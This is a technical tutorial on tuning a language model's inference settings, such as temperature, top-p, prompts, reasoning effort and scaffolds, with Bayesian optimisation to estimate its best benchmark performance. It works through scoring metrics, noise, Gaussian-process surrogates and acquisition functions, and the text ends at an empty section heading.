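# Bayesian optimisation of inference settings to find a language model's best performance

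## Background: model settings, benchmark scores and elicitation

Bayesian optimisation is a method for finding the input that maximises a function when each evaluation is slow or costly and nobody has a usable formula for the function. Engineers have used it in design work for decades, and machine-learning researchers use it widely to choose training settings. It can also be applied to a trained language model. The input is then a set of choices about how to run the model, such as how much randomness to allow and how to word the instructions. The output is the model's score on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a marking scheme. These choices can change the score considerably without changing the model, so searching over them helps estimate the model's best performance.

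### How a model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) describes how an algorithm builds the vocabulary of tokens by repeatedly merging the pair of symbols that most often occur side by side. An English vocabulary has on the order of ten thousand tokens. Given some text, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. A decoding procedure then picks one token and appends it to the text, and the model computes new probabilities for the longer text. This repeats until the procedure picks a special end-of-sequence token or reaches a length limit.

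Much of the variation between runs comes from how each token is picked. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of decoding methods, divides them into deterministic and random ones. Greedy decoding is deterministic. It always takes the most probable token, so it can miss a more probable sentence that begins with a less probable word. Sampling draws the next token at random according to the probabilities. A number called the temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens, and higher values make it more random. Because every later probability depends on the tokens before it, one unusual draw early on can change the rest of the answer.

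A calculation adapted from Miller (2024), *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows how temperature can change a score. Suppose a model answers true/false questions with a single token, and the probability it gives to the right token is spread evenly, across questions, between 1/3 and 1. At temperature 1, the model samples its answers from those probabilities and gets two thirds of the questions right on average. At temperature 0 (greedy decoding), it gets a question right whenever the right token has more than half the probability, which is true for three quarters of the questions. The score therefore rises from 67% to 75% with no change to the model. If the probabilities ran from 0 to 2/3 instead, the same switch would lower the score from 33% to 25%. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) starts from the premise that real problems also differ in this way, with some best solved at low temperature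 and others gaining from more exploration.

An *inference configuration* consists of the decoding settings (such as temperature), the prompt, the token limits, the number of responses, and any scaffold, which is the program that manages a model's calls, tools, memory and voting. The *default configuration* is the untuned one that a provider or a benchmark's developers use. A *trial* is one run of all or part of the benchmark under one configuration, and it produces a score.

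### Three scores

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of questions the model gets right with one response each, which researchers also call pass@1.

If the model may give k responses, pass@k is the probability that at least one of them is right. The standard way to estimate it comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, who tested Codex, an OpenAI model for writing Python, on 164 programming problems with automatic tests. For each problem they generated n responses, with n at least as large as k, and counted the number c that passed. Then

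pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

averaged over problems, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k responses that contain no correct one. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the worked example has 50 correct responses out of 200, which gives a pass@1 of 0.25 and a pass@10 of about 0.94.

Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one response and 70.2% with 100, but the higher score depends on knowing which of the 100 responses works. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the score of an oracle that has access to the tests and picks the best of k responses. A further-trained version of Codex solved 37.7% of the problems with a single response and 77.5% when the oracle picked from 100. Picking the one of the 100 whose tokens had the highest average log-probability, which doesn't require the tests, solved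 44.5%.

The best configuration also depends on the choice of score. For one of their smaller models, Chen and colleagues found the best temperature to be 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. Higher temperatures make the responses more varied, which lowers the accuracy of any single response but raises the chance that at least one in a hundred succeeds.

Majority vote, also called self-consistency, needs no oracle. The model answers the same question several times and the scaffold returns the most frequent final answer. How well this works depends on whether the wrong answers agree with each other. *Which Answers Agree?* (Gui, Chen and Shen, 2026) shows this with a pool of 20 responses, eight of them correct, from which nine are drawn at random to vote. The vote is right 20.5% of the time if all 12 wrong responses give the same answer, and 97.8% of the time if they all give different answers.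 In both cases pass@1 is 40% and pass@9 is above 99%, so neither metric predicts how accurate the vote will be. *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026) uses the gap between pass@k and majority-vote accuracy to measure headroom, the share of questions on which a right answer was among the samples but the vote failed to pick it.

### How noisy a score is

A benchmark contains a limited number of questions, so its score is an estimate. For an accuracy p measured on m independent questions with one response each, the standard error, the typical size of the chance error, is

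sqrt(p(1 − p) / m).

With p = 0.6 and m = 200, the standard error is about 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so a measured accuracy of 60% is compatible with a true accuracy from about 53% to 67%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

Miller splits the chance error into a part from the choice of questions, which he treats as a random draw from a much larger imaginary pool, and a part from the randomness of the answers. In his example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. The randomness of the answers then accounts for two thirds of the variance (the square of the standard error) when the model answers each question once. Averaging two answers per question cuts the total variance by a third, averaging four cuts it by half, and no number of repeats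 can cut it by more than two thirds.

If every trial uses the same questions, an unusually easy set raises all the scores together and has little effect on how the configurations rank. But random variation in the model's answers does affect the ranking, because the same configuration, run twice at a temperature above zero, will usually get two different scores.

### Elicitation

Elicitation means trying to get a model to perform at its full ability. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists the usual techniques: prompts that encourage the model to plan or to break a task into parts, access to tools such as a command line, choosing the best of several responses, agent scaffolds, and setups in which several copies of a model criticise one another. AISI cites research estimating that such techniques improve performance about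 as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute.

Evaluators who test for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at breaking into computer networks or knowledge useful for making biological weapons, want the highest score the model can reach. A determined attacker can try many configurations and needs only one that works, so a low score from a single weak configuration is weak evidence of what the attacker could achieve. The *elicitation gap* is the capability that a given elicitation effort fails to reveal. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues that a developer's own capability evaluation is a lower bound, since an outsider with a better scaffold or more computing power can exceed it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concluded that tests could not yet rule out a given harmful capability and named more reliable elicitation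 as a research priority.

A model's measured performance can depend heavily on its token limit. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimated the length of cybersecurity tasks that the best models complete 80% of the time, with length measured as the time a skilled human would need. The estimate was roughly 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with a limit of 50 million.

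Readers of published scores often cannot tell how much effort went into getting the model's best performance. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited thousands of academic papers that evaluate language models in *Frontier Lag*. Only 21.2% of the full-text articles on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning mode, which lets a model work through a problem at length before answering, was on or off. They write that a capability claim without its settings "is really just a claim about a testing configuration".

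Ordinary users may care more about the typical score than the best one, because someone who asks a question once gets one answer. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let models submit answers repeatedly and gave full credit if any submission was correct. When they counted only the first or the last submission, which is closer to real use, solve rates fell on most of their benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, where models reached a good answer and then moved away from it. Solve rates did not drop on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software-engineering tasks.

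For dangerous capabilities, the right score to maximise depends on whether the attacker can recognise success. Someone running code to break into a server finds out at once whether it worked, so pass@k is a fair measure of the threat. However, a person following chemical instructions may have no safe way to test a hundred versions, in which case pass@1 or majority vote is a better measure.

### The search problem

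Let x be an inference configuration and f(x) the score it would get without random variation. The task is to find the x that maximises f(x), using trials that return f(x) plus noise.

Finding the best settings is hard for three reasons, which *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (Frazier, 2018) lists as typical of problems that suit the method. First, the function that maps settings to a score is a black box, meaning it has no known structure that an algorithm could exploit. Second, there is no gradient to show which small changes to the settings would raise the score. Third, each evaluation takes a lot of computation, which typically limits the search to a few hundred evaluations at most. A trial of 200 questions with five responses each requires 1,000 model responses, and agent tasks take far more computation. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 30 million tokens per attempt on SWE-Bench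 Pro, so one attempt at each of their 100 tasks could use 3 billion tokens.

The simplest approach is grid search, which tries every combination of a few values for each setting. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) used a grid of four prompts and six temperatures, or 24 configurations, for a system that infers programs. Accuracy varied across the grid by 0.18 for the most sensitive model and by 0.07 for the least sensitive, and no prompt was best for every model. Each configuration was tested on only about 100 problems, so differences of a few hundredths were within sampling noise. Grids also grow quickly as settings are added, and a third setting with five values would have required 120 configurations.

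Random search draws the value of every setting at random for each trial. Bergstra and Bengio (2012), in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, compared it with grid search on the training settings of neural networks, and random search found networks as good or better in a small fraction of the computing time. This is because random search tries more values of each setting. If the prompt hardly matters, a grid of 24 trials has tested only six temperatures, four times each, while 24 random trials have tested 24 different temperatures. Neither method uses the scores from earlier trials to choose later ones.

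Bayesian optimisation does use them. It runs as a loop:

1. Run an *initial sample*, a set of trials at random or evenly spread configurations.
2. Fit a *surrogate model* to the scores. This is a cheap statistical model that predicts the score of any untried configuration and how uncertain that prediction is.
3. Use an *acquisition function*, a rule that turns those predictions into a single value for each candidate, and choose the candidate with the highest value.
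4. Run a trial there. This is a *guided trial*, or iteration.
5. Refit the surrogate with the new score included, and return to step 3 until the budget runs out.

The acquisition function has to balance exploitation and exploration. *Hyperparameter Optimization* (2021) describes exploitation as trying configurations that the surrogate predicts will do well, and exploration as trying those where its predictions are very uncertain, usually because no earlier trial was close to them. The method saves compute because a computer can quickly check thousands of candidates against the surrogate before running the language model.

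*Optimizing Large Language Models for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance* (2026) used Bayesian optimisation to tune one setting, the temperature of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, for judging whether a drug had caused a suspected side effect. The search ran between 0 and 2, and a grid sweep supplied the starting data. The surrogate was a Gaussian process, which gives every temperature a normal distribution over its score. The acquisition function selected the temperature most likely to beat the best result so far by at least a small margin. A fine grid would also have been practical for a single setting. A surrogate becomes more useful as the number of settings grows and each trial takes more compute.

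When the budget runs out, the search has to return one configuration. Frazier says this can be either the configuration with the highest observed score or the one with the highest average score predicted by the surrogate. These can differ when scores are noisy, because the highest observed score may be partly luck.

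## Which settings can be tuned and how much they change scores

A search over inference configurations needs a *search space*, a list of the settings the search may change and the values each can take. Including a setting that hardly affects the score wastes trials, and leaving out one that matters can prevent the search from finding the best configuration. Which settings to include depends on what each one does, how much it changes scores, and whether the provider lets users change it.

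### Temperature and top-p

Before picking a token, the model gives every token i in its vocabulary a number z_i, called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities, and the temperature T divides each logit first:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between logits, which makes the likeliest tokens likelier still, and a temperature above 1 narrows them. The order of the tokens never changes. The formula breaks down at T = 0, so software treats that value as an instruction to decode greedily.

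Top-p, also called nucleus sampling, removes unlikely tokens. The software ranks the tokens by probability and keeps the smallest group of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. It then rescales the probabilities in that group to sum to 1 and samples from it.

Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, A, B and C, with logits 2, 1 and 0. If the software applies the temperature before top-p, as is usual, the result is:

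| Temperature | A | B | C | Kept at top-p 0.9 | Kept at top-p 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% | A, B | A |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% | A, B | A |
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% | A, B, C | A |

At temperature 1 and top-p 0.9, A and B have 91% of the probability, so the software drops C and picks A 73% of the time and B 27%. Raising the temperature to 2 brings C back, because A and B then have only 81%. With top-p at 0.5, A alone reaches the threshold at all three temperatures, so decoding is greedy and switching between them has no effect. The two settings *interact*, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of the other. Tuning them one at a time can therefore miss a good pair of values.

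Unlikely tokens harm long answers most. If each token has a 0.1% chance of being a mistake that ruins the answer, a five-token answer avoids such mistakes 99.5% of the time, but a 500-token program does so only 61% of the time.

Developers recommend quite different starting settings for their models. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) used the recommended settings for three open-weight models. These were a temperature of 0.6 and top-p of 0.95 for Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, 0.7 and 0.8 for Qwen3-8B, and 1.0 and 1.0 for gpt-oss-20b.

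### The other settings and their types

Temperature and top-p are *continuous* settings, which can take any value in a range. *Integer* settings take whole numbers, and *categorical* settings take one option from a list. A *conditional* setting has an effect only when another setting has a particular value.

| Setting | What it controls | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature, top-p | Randomness in picking each token | Continuous |
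| Repetition penalty | How strongly decoding discourages tokens that have already appeared | Continuous |
| Token limit | Maximum length of a response | Integer |
| Number of responses | Attempts at each question | Integer |
| Number of few-shot examples | Solved questions in the prompt, ahead of the real one | Integer |
| Choice of few-shot examples | Which solved questions the prompt contains | Categorical, and conditional on there being any |
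| Prompt template | Fixed text and formatting around each question | Categorical |
| Reasoning effort | How long the model works on a problem before answering | Categorical, with an order |
| Scaffold | How the surrounding program uses the model | Categorical |

A setting's type matters because a Gaussian process assumes that similar configurations score similarly. Temperatures of 0.6 and 0.7 are close together, but two prompts have no natural distance between them, so a search over wording first needs to represent prompts as numbers. Reasoning effort levels have an order, but no defined distance between "medium" and "high".

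Tuning some settings rarely improves scores. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*, varied the repetition penalty for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and found that the default of 1.0 worked best in most cases. The model did better at 0.9 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and they suggest this is because a solution has to repeat numbers from the question.

The token limit mostly needs to be high enough for the model to finish its answer. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) tested small reasoning models on mathematics problems and found that lowering the limit cut responses off before the answer and reduced the score. Responses that came close to the 32,000-token limit were almost always wrong. But longer responses were wrong more often even when they finished normally, so a higher limit would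 not have corrected all the responses that came close to it.

The number of responses has a large effect if the score is pass@k. *SOOHAK* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gave models three attempts at each of 340 mathematics problems at graduate or near-research level. GPT-5 averaged 26.4% per attempt and had a pass@3 of 40.9%. For Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 10.4% and 18.8%.

The best temperature also depends on the number of responses. Donato, Mariani and colleagues (2025), in *Studying How Configurations Impact Code Generation in LLMs*, asked GPT-4o to write 548 Java methods, ten times at each of four temperatures, with top-p at 0.95. The share of responses that compiled and passed the tests barely changed, from 36.4% at temperature 0 to 37.7% at temperature 2. But GPT-4o got more of the methods right at least once in ten attempts at the higher temperatures, and did slightly better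 at 1.2 than at 2. At temperature 0, extra attempts added little because they tended to repeat the same mistakes. Chen and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in Codex, whose best temperature rose with the number of responses.

Donato and colleagues also concluded that top-p matters much more than temperature, but this result is harder to accept. With the temperature at 1.2, lowering top-p from 0.95 to 0 raised the share of successful responses from 37.6% to 49.3%. Setting either top-p or temperature to 0 should make the model always choose the most likely token (greedy decoding), so the two settings should score about the same, but a temperature of 0 scored 36.4%. Repeated attempts at top-p 0 also kept finding new solutions, though greedy decoding should give much the same response each time. Something else may have differed between the runs, such as the version of GPT-4o behind the service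 or how it handled a value of zero.

### What current models let users change

Providers of leading closed models have been withdrawing temperature, an obvious setting to tune. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, returns an error if a request sets both temperature and top-p, according to Anthropic's migration guide. Claude Opus 4.7 dropped both settings, according to OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many companies' models. It also dropped the option to set a fixed number of reasoning tokens, and added an effort level called "xhigh", between "high" and "max".

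OpenRouter ignores a temperature setting for Claude Opus 4.7 instead of rejecting the request. An automated search over temperature would therefore receive no error message. It would test the same configuration at every temperature, and its surrogate model would be fitting noise.

Restrictions can also limit what the scaffold does. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* directs users to choose among effort levels and warns that the model does not support forced tool use. A scaffold can still offer the model a tool, but a request that forces the model to call one returns an error.

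OpenAI's reasoning models generally don't accept sampling settings, according to a table on its developer forum, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*. GPT-5.2 is an exception, but it allows temperature and top-p only when reasoning effort is "none", its default. Temperature is therefore a conditional setting, and a search space that combines "high" effort with a temperature of 0.3 contains configurations that cannot run. OpenAI's *Changelog* for July 2026 lists further effort options for the GPT-5.6 models, a "max" level and a Pro mode.

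An API can reject a value that its documentation lists. One developer reported on Google's forum that Gemini 3 Flash rejected the *reasoning_effort* level "minimal", although the documentation included it. The error message listed the valid values as high, medium, low and none. It makes sense to test each value in the search space with one cheap request before starting the optimisation.

For closed reasoning models, the search shifts towards reasoning effort, prompts, token limits, the number of responses and the scaffold. Many of these settings are categorical, which makes their effects harder for the surrogate to model. Anyone running an open-weight model still controls every decoding setting, and most of the evidence on temperature comes from open-weight models or older closed ones.

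### How far temperature and top-p move scores

Hochlehnert and colleagues found that accuracy on mathematics problems varied by up to 15% across temperatures and up to 8% across top-p values. They tested nine models with about 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, most of them trained to reason at length, on AIME'24 (30 problems), AMC'23 (40 problems) and MATH500 (500 problems). They varied the temperature from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 with top-p at 0.9, then varied top-p over the same range with the temperature at 0.8. For each setting, they averaged ten runs on the two small benchmarks and three on MATH500.

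Some of that difference is due to chance. On AIME'24, one extra correct answer adds 3.3 percentage points, and single runs of the same model with the same settings had standard deviations of 5 to 15 points on the benchmarks overall. In a later set of ten runs, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B averaged 28.7% on AIME'24 with a standard deviation of 4.8 points, which gives the average a standard error of about 1.5 points. Even if temperature had no effect, the highest and lowest of eleven such averages would differ by about 5 points. The largest such gap among nine models would be larger still.

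By this estimate, noise could account for much of the 8% and less of the 15%. Higher temperatures gave better peak accuracy on all three benchmarks, and higher top-p values generally helped, a pattern that noise would not produce. However, higher temperatures also made single runs less repeatable. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend tuning these settings separately for each model and then keeping them fixed across tasks.

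Yang and colleagues found that temperature had almost no effect on average accuracy. They tested their three models on TriviaQA (general knowledge), GSM8K and MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), at the recommended temperature, half that and a quarter of that. In their main experiments they sampled 100 responses per question. The largest change in average accuracy for any one model and benchmark was 1.2 percentage points, for gpt-oss-20b on TriviaQA, which scored 65.1% at temperature 1 and 66.3% at 0.5.

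The two results are compatible because the studies were set up differently. Yang and colleagues used much larger benchmarks and many more responses per question, so chance contributed far less to the differences between temperatures. They also tested a narrower range, with no greedy decoding and nothing above the recommended temperature, so their study cannot show what happens at either extreme. On GSM8K, all three models already scored above 93%, which left little room for improvement.

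Model type probably matters as well. Most of the models in the Hochlehnert study are small and write thousands of tokens of reasoning, so an early error can affect many later steps. Two of the three models in the Yang study answered without a long reasoning phase. The third, gpt-oss-20b, is a reasoning model and was still stable, so reasoning alone does not make a model sensitive to temperature, though its questions were much easier than competition mathematics.

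Changing a setting can also affect results on individual questions while barely moving the average. When Yang and colleagues cut the temperature of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct from 0.6 to 0.15, its accuracy on TriviaQA rose by less than one point because gains on some questions offset losses on others. Its estimated chance of answering a single question correctly typically changed by about ten points, though part of that change is sampling noise.

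Much larger differences appear when sampling has no top-p cut-off. Song and colleagues compared greedy decoding with sampling at temperature 1 and top-p 1, which keeps every token in the vocabulary. They averaged 128 sampled runs on GSM8K and on HumanEval, the 164 programming problems first used to test Codex, and 32 runs on MMLU-Redux, a corrected subset of MMLU. Some of their results, in per cent, were:

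| Model | GSM8K, greedy / sampled | HumanEval, greedy / sampled | MMLU-Redux, greedy / sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 84.5 / 83.8 | 89.6 / 84.1 | 82.6 / 82.4 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 67.6 / 64.4 | 58.5 / 31.8 | 47.8 / 50.7 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 83.5 / 72.0 | 67.7 / 48.2 | 64.4 / 61.7 |

Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 27 points lower on HumanEval with sampling than with greedy decoding, but 3 points higher on MMLU-Redux. One wrong token can break a long program, whereas a multiple-choice answer has few ways to go wrong. On AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests, most models did better with sampling. The decoding method also changed which model scored higher on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests. Qwen2-7B-Instruct narrowly beat Llama-3-8B-Instruct with greedy decoding, by 23.7% to 23.5%, but lost with sampling, by 16.1% to 18.4%.

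These models date from around 2024, and the stronger GPT-4-Turbo was much less sensitive than the small ones on most of the benchmarks, so a 27-point gain shouldn't be expected from tuning the temperature of a current model. The comparison is more useful for choosing the range of temperatures to search. At temperature 1.5, Llama-3-8B-Instruct could barely solve any problems on GSM8K or HumanEval, so trials in that region would have been wasted. But GPT-4o still worked at temperature 2 in the Java study, where top-p was 0.95. A sensible upper limit for temperature depends on the model and on top-p.

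Song and colleagues' results favoured greedy decoding, while Hochlehnert and colleagues found that higher temperatures help. The results may differ because Hochlehnert and colleagues kept top-p at 0.9, which removes the unlikely tokens that make a high temperature risky, and because the two studies' models were trained differently.

Greedy decoding does not make trials noise-free either. In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) ran language models on the same tasks up to 30 times per configuration. For three scaffolds built on GPT-4.1 Nano, they compared temperatures of 0, 0.35 and 0.7. Average scores changed only marginally, and scores at temperature 0 were about as spread out as those at 0.7. They suspect the variation comes from the provider's hardware, the way the provider groups requests, and random steps in the scaffolds.

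Hardware and evaluation software can affect scores even when researchers run the model themselves. Hochlehnert and colleagues repeated one evaluation on five computing clusters, and scores on AIME'24 varied by up to 8% for one model and 6% for another. Switching from one evaluation program to another left one model's score unchanged at 26.6% but lowered another's from 22.2% to 17.7%. If a search spreads its trials over different machines or software, such differences could look like the effect of a setting.

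### How far prompts, reasoning effort and scaffolds move scores

These settings can still be tuned when a model's temperature is fixed, and some have large effects. Potatmitis and colleagues rewrote the prompts for ten scaffolds to state the answer format more clearly, and improved the parsers, the programs that extract the final answer from a response. All runs used GPT-4.1 Nano, and average scores rose by 0.04 to 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. The simplest method, asking the question directly, gained most, rising from 0.11 to 0.31. Majority voting rose from 0.23 to 0.41, matching a planning method that had cost nearly eight times as much to run.

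Part of this gain came from parsing the answers better. A strict parser gives a correct answer zero if its format is unexpected, and much of a search over prompts would then go towards fixing the format. Fixing the parser before the search starts avoids this. The improvements raised scores but did not make trials more reliable, since the spread between repeated runs stayed about as wide as before.

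Hochlehnert and colleagues compared three prompt formats. Models trained to follow instructions did best with a prompt written for mathematics inside their own chat template, the formatting that marks where the user's message begins and ends. They did worse when the question had no template. An evaluator who accidentally leaves out the template will underestimate the model, and tuning the temperature is unlikely to reveal why.

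The evidence on reasoning effort is mixed. Potatmitis and colleagues raised it from minimal to high for GPT-5 nano, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, with ten runs at each level. Token use rose steadily, but differences in average score were too small to separate from run-to-run variation. These were small or fast models on short tasks such as arithmetic puzzles, short programs and sonnets. In AISI's cybersecurity results, a higher token limit let models complete far longer tasks, which suggests that extra computation helps more when the work is long. Fixing reasoning effort at a low level because of results on short tasks would therefore be unwise.

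The choice of scaffold changed scores the most in the *ReasonBENCH* tests. Before the prompt improvements, GPT-4.1 Nano averaged 0.09 with the worst scaffold and 0.45 with the best. The worst scaffold, a tree search that explores one line of reasoning at a time, scored lower than direct questioning and cost about twenty times as much. Its failures on several tasks looked like format mismatches, since other scaffolds got correct answers from the same model.

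Several of these scaffolds depend on an evaluator, a component that judges partial solutions and decides which to pursue. Potatmitis and colleagues tested its importance on the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24 and a computer can work out whether a partial solution can still succeed. When they replaced the usual imperfect evaluator with one that was always right, average scores rose for all three scaffolds they tried, and results varied less between repeated runs. Of the four changes they tested (temperature, prompts and parsers, reasoning effort and the evaluator), only this one reduced the variation. The perfect evaluator also gave the scaffolds information that is unavailable on most tasks, so the improvement is an upper limit on what a better evaluator could achieve there.

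## How the surrogate model chooses the next setting to try

After the initial sample, the search must choose among many untested configurations using only a few noisy scores. A Gaussian process is the standard surrogate for continuous settings such as temperature. A tree-structured Parzen estimator often suits search spaces with many categorical or conditional settings.

### The Gaussian process

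A Gaussian process (GP) models the true score f(x) of each configuration x as normally distributed. It also models the scores of any group of configurations as jointly normal, so a trial at one configuration changes the predictions for others.

Two functions define the GP before any trials. The *prior mean* m is the expected score of an untested configuration. As Garnett (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization*, explains, most users make it a constant, because predictions far from any trial fall back to the prior mean and a more elaborate guess could mislead the search there. The *kernel* k(x, x′) is the covariance between the scores at x and x′. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel,

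k(x, x′) = s² exp(−d² / (2ℓ²)),

where d is the distance between x and x′. The prior standard deviation s sets how far scores typically lie from m, and the length scale ℓ sets how far a setting has to move before the score can change much. Two configurations one length scale apart have a correlation of 0.61, and at three length scales it is 0.01. If the search covers several settings, each can have its own length scale.

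This kernel assumes an extremely smooth curve, which Garnett notes is often unrealistic. He describes the Matérn 5/2 kernel as a prudent default:

k(x, x′) = s² (1 + √5 d/ℓ + 5d²/(3ℓ²)) exp(−√5 d/ℓ).

It allows rougher curves, and its correlation at one length scale is 0.52.

Each trial returns y = f(x) + noise, where the noise is normal with mean zero and variance σ_n². After n trials, the GP's prediction for any configuration x is a normal distribution with mean and variance

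μ(x) = m + k(x)ᵀ (K + σ_n² I)⁻¹ (y − m)

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + σ_n² I)⁻¹ k(x).

Here

- y is the list of n observed scores, and y − m is how far each one lies from the prior mean;
- k(x) is the list of n covariances between x and the tested configurations;
- K is the n-by-n table of covariances between the tested configurations;
- I is the identity matrix, so σ_n² I adds the noise variance to the diagonal of K;
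- ᵀ turns a column into a row, and ⁻¹ is the matrix inverse.

This is the *posterior*, the prediction after taking the trials into account. Its mean is the prior mean plus a weighted sum of the differences y − m between the observed scores and the prior mean. With m, s, ℓ and σ_n fixed, its variance depends on the locations of the trials but not their scores, so a surprising score moves the mean without increasing the uncertainty.

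Software usually fits those four numbers to the trials. Frazier describes three ways to do it: take the values that make the observed scores most probable, do the same with a penalty on implausible values, or average the predictions over many plausible values. The penalty helps when the first method gives a curve that varies far too quickly or too slowly, which is a risk with only a few trials.

### Two trials, worked through

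Suppose an evaluator is tuning temperature between 0 and 2. The surrogate's prior for accuracy has a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and its kernel is squared-exponential with length scale 0.4. The noise standard deviation is 0.03, about the standard error of an accuracy near 60% on 270 questions. One trial at temperature 0.2 has scored 0.58, and another at temperature 1.0 has scored 0.64.

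The prior variance is 0.05² = 0.0025 and the noise variance is 0.03² = 0.0009, so each diagonal entry of K + σ_n² I is 0.0034. The two temperatures are two length scales apart, so their correlation is exp(−2) = 0.135 and each off-diagonal entry is 0.0025 × 0.135 = 0.00034. Multiplying the inverse of this matrix by the surprises, −0.02 and +0.04, gives weights of −7.12 and 12.47.

At temperature 1.4, the covariances with the two trials are 0.000028 and 0.001516. The posterior mean is 0.60 − 0.000028 × 7.12 + 0.001516 × 12.47 = 0.619. The trials reduce the prior variance of 0.0025 by 0.00068, which leaves a standard deviation of 0.043.

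At 0.8, the covariances are 0.000812 and 0.002206. The posterior mean is 0.60 − 0.0058 + 0.0275 = 0.622, with a standard deviation of 0.031. At 1.0, where the score was 0.64, the posterior mean is only 0.629, because the GP's noise term accounts for part of the high score.

The next trial could use 0.8, which has the higher predicted performance, or 1.4, where the prediction is slightly lower but less certain. The choice depends on the acquisition function.

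### Acquisition functions

Let f* be the best value so far, Φ the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and φ its density. Let μ and σ be the posterior mean and standard deviation at the candidate x.

*Probability of improvement* is the chance that the candidate beats f* by at least a margin ε:

PI(x) = Φ((μ − f* − ε) / σ).

Probability of improvement does not account for how far a setting might exceed the margin, ε. When ε is zero, the search therefore favours settings near the best trial that are likely to give tiny gains. In one of Garnett's examples, a search with no margin missed the maximum in 20 trials, while one with a margin of a tenth of the predicted range found it on the 15th.

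*Expected improvement* also counts how large the gain would be. The improvement is f(x) − f* if that is positive and zero otherwise, and its average over the posterior is

EI(x) = (μ − f*) Φ(z) + σ φ(z), where z = (μ − f*) / σ.

It increases with both μ and σ, so it rewards high predictions and high uncertainty without a separate parameter to balance them.

*Upper confidence bound* scores each candidate by an optimistic estimate:

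UCB(x) = μ + βσ.

A larger β makes the search explore more. Garnett reports that users commonly choose a 99.9% bound, which corresponds to a β of about 3.1.

*Thompson sampling* draws one complete curve at random from the posterior and runs the next trial at that curve's highest point. In the worked example, about 40% of these curves are higher at 1.4 than at 1.0. How quickly Thompson sampling finds the maximum depends heavily on luck. On Garnett's test problem, one run reached it on the 8th trial and another on the 78th.

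Noise complicates expected improvement because nobody knows the true value of f*. The highest observed score, 0.64 here, may be partly luck. The highest posterior mean among the tested configurations, 0.629, is a safer substitute for f*, but the formula still assumes that the next trial will reveal the candidate's exact score.

*Noisy expected improvement* does not make that assumption. Garnett defines it as the average amount by which one more noisy trial would raise the highest posterior mean among the tested configurations, including the new one. He also describes a version by Letham and colleagues that averages the noise-free formula over plausible true scores for the past trials. This version is zero at every tested configuration, so it never repeats a trial. Letham and colleagues regard the extra exploration as helpful, but Garnett advises against such approximations when noise is high.

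For the worked example, taking f* as 0.629, the results are:

| | Temperature 0.8 | Temperature 1.0 | Temperature 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean ± standard deviation | 0.622 ± 0.031 | 0.629 ± 0.026 | 0.619 ± 0.043 |
| Probability of improvement, no margin | 41.0% | 50.0% | 40.7% |
| Probability of improvement, margin 0.02 | 19% | 22% | 24% |
| Expected improvement | 0.0092 | 0.0102 | 0.0125 |
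| Upper confidence bound, β = 2 | 0.684 | 0.680 | 0.704 |
| Noisy expected improvement (Garnett's version) | 0.0012 | below 0.0001 | 0.0065 |

Expected improvement scores 1.4 higher than 0.8, even though 1.4 has the lower mean, because its wider distribution makes a large gain more likely. Probability of improvement scores 0.8 very slightly higher without a margin, but scores 1.4 higher with a margin of 0.02. Upper confidence bound scores 0.8 higher only if β is below about 0.26.

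Accounting for noise makes the preference for 1.4 much stronger. The scores at 0.8 and 1.0 are strongly correlated, so a trial at 0.8 would mostly raise or lower both estimates together and rarely change which is higher. Across the whole range from 0 to 2, ordinary expected improvement peaks near 1.35 and the noisy version near 1.6.

### Tree-structured Parzen estimators

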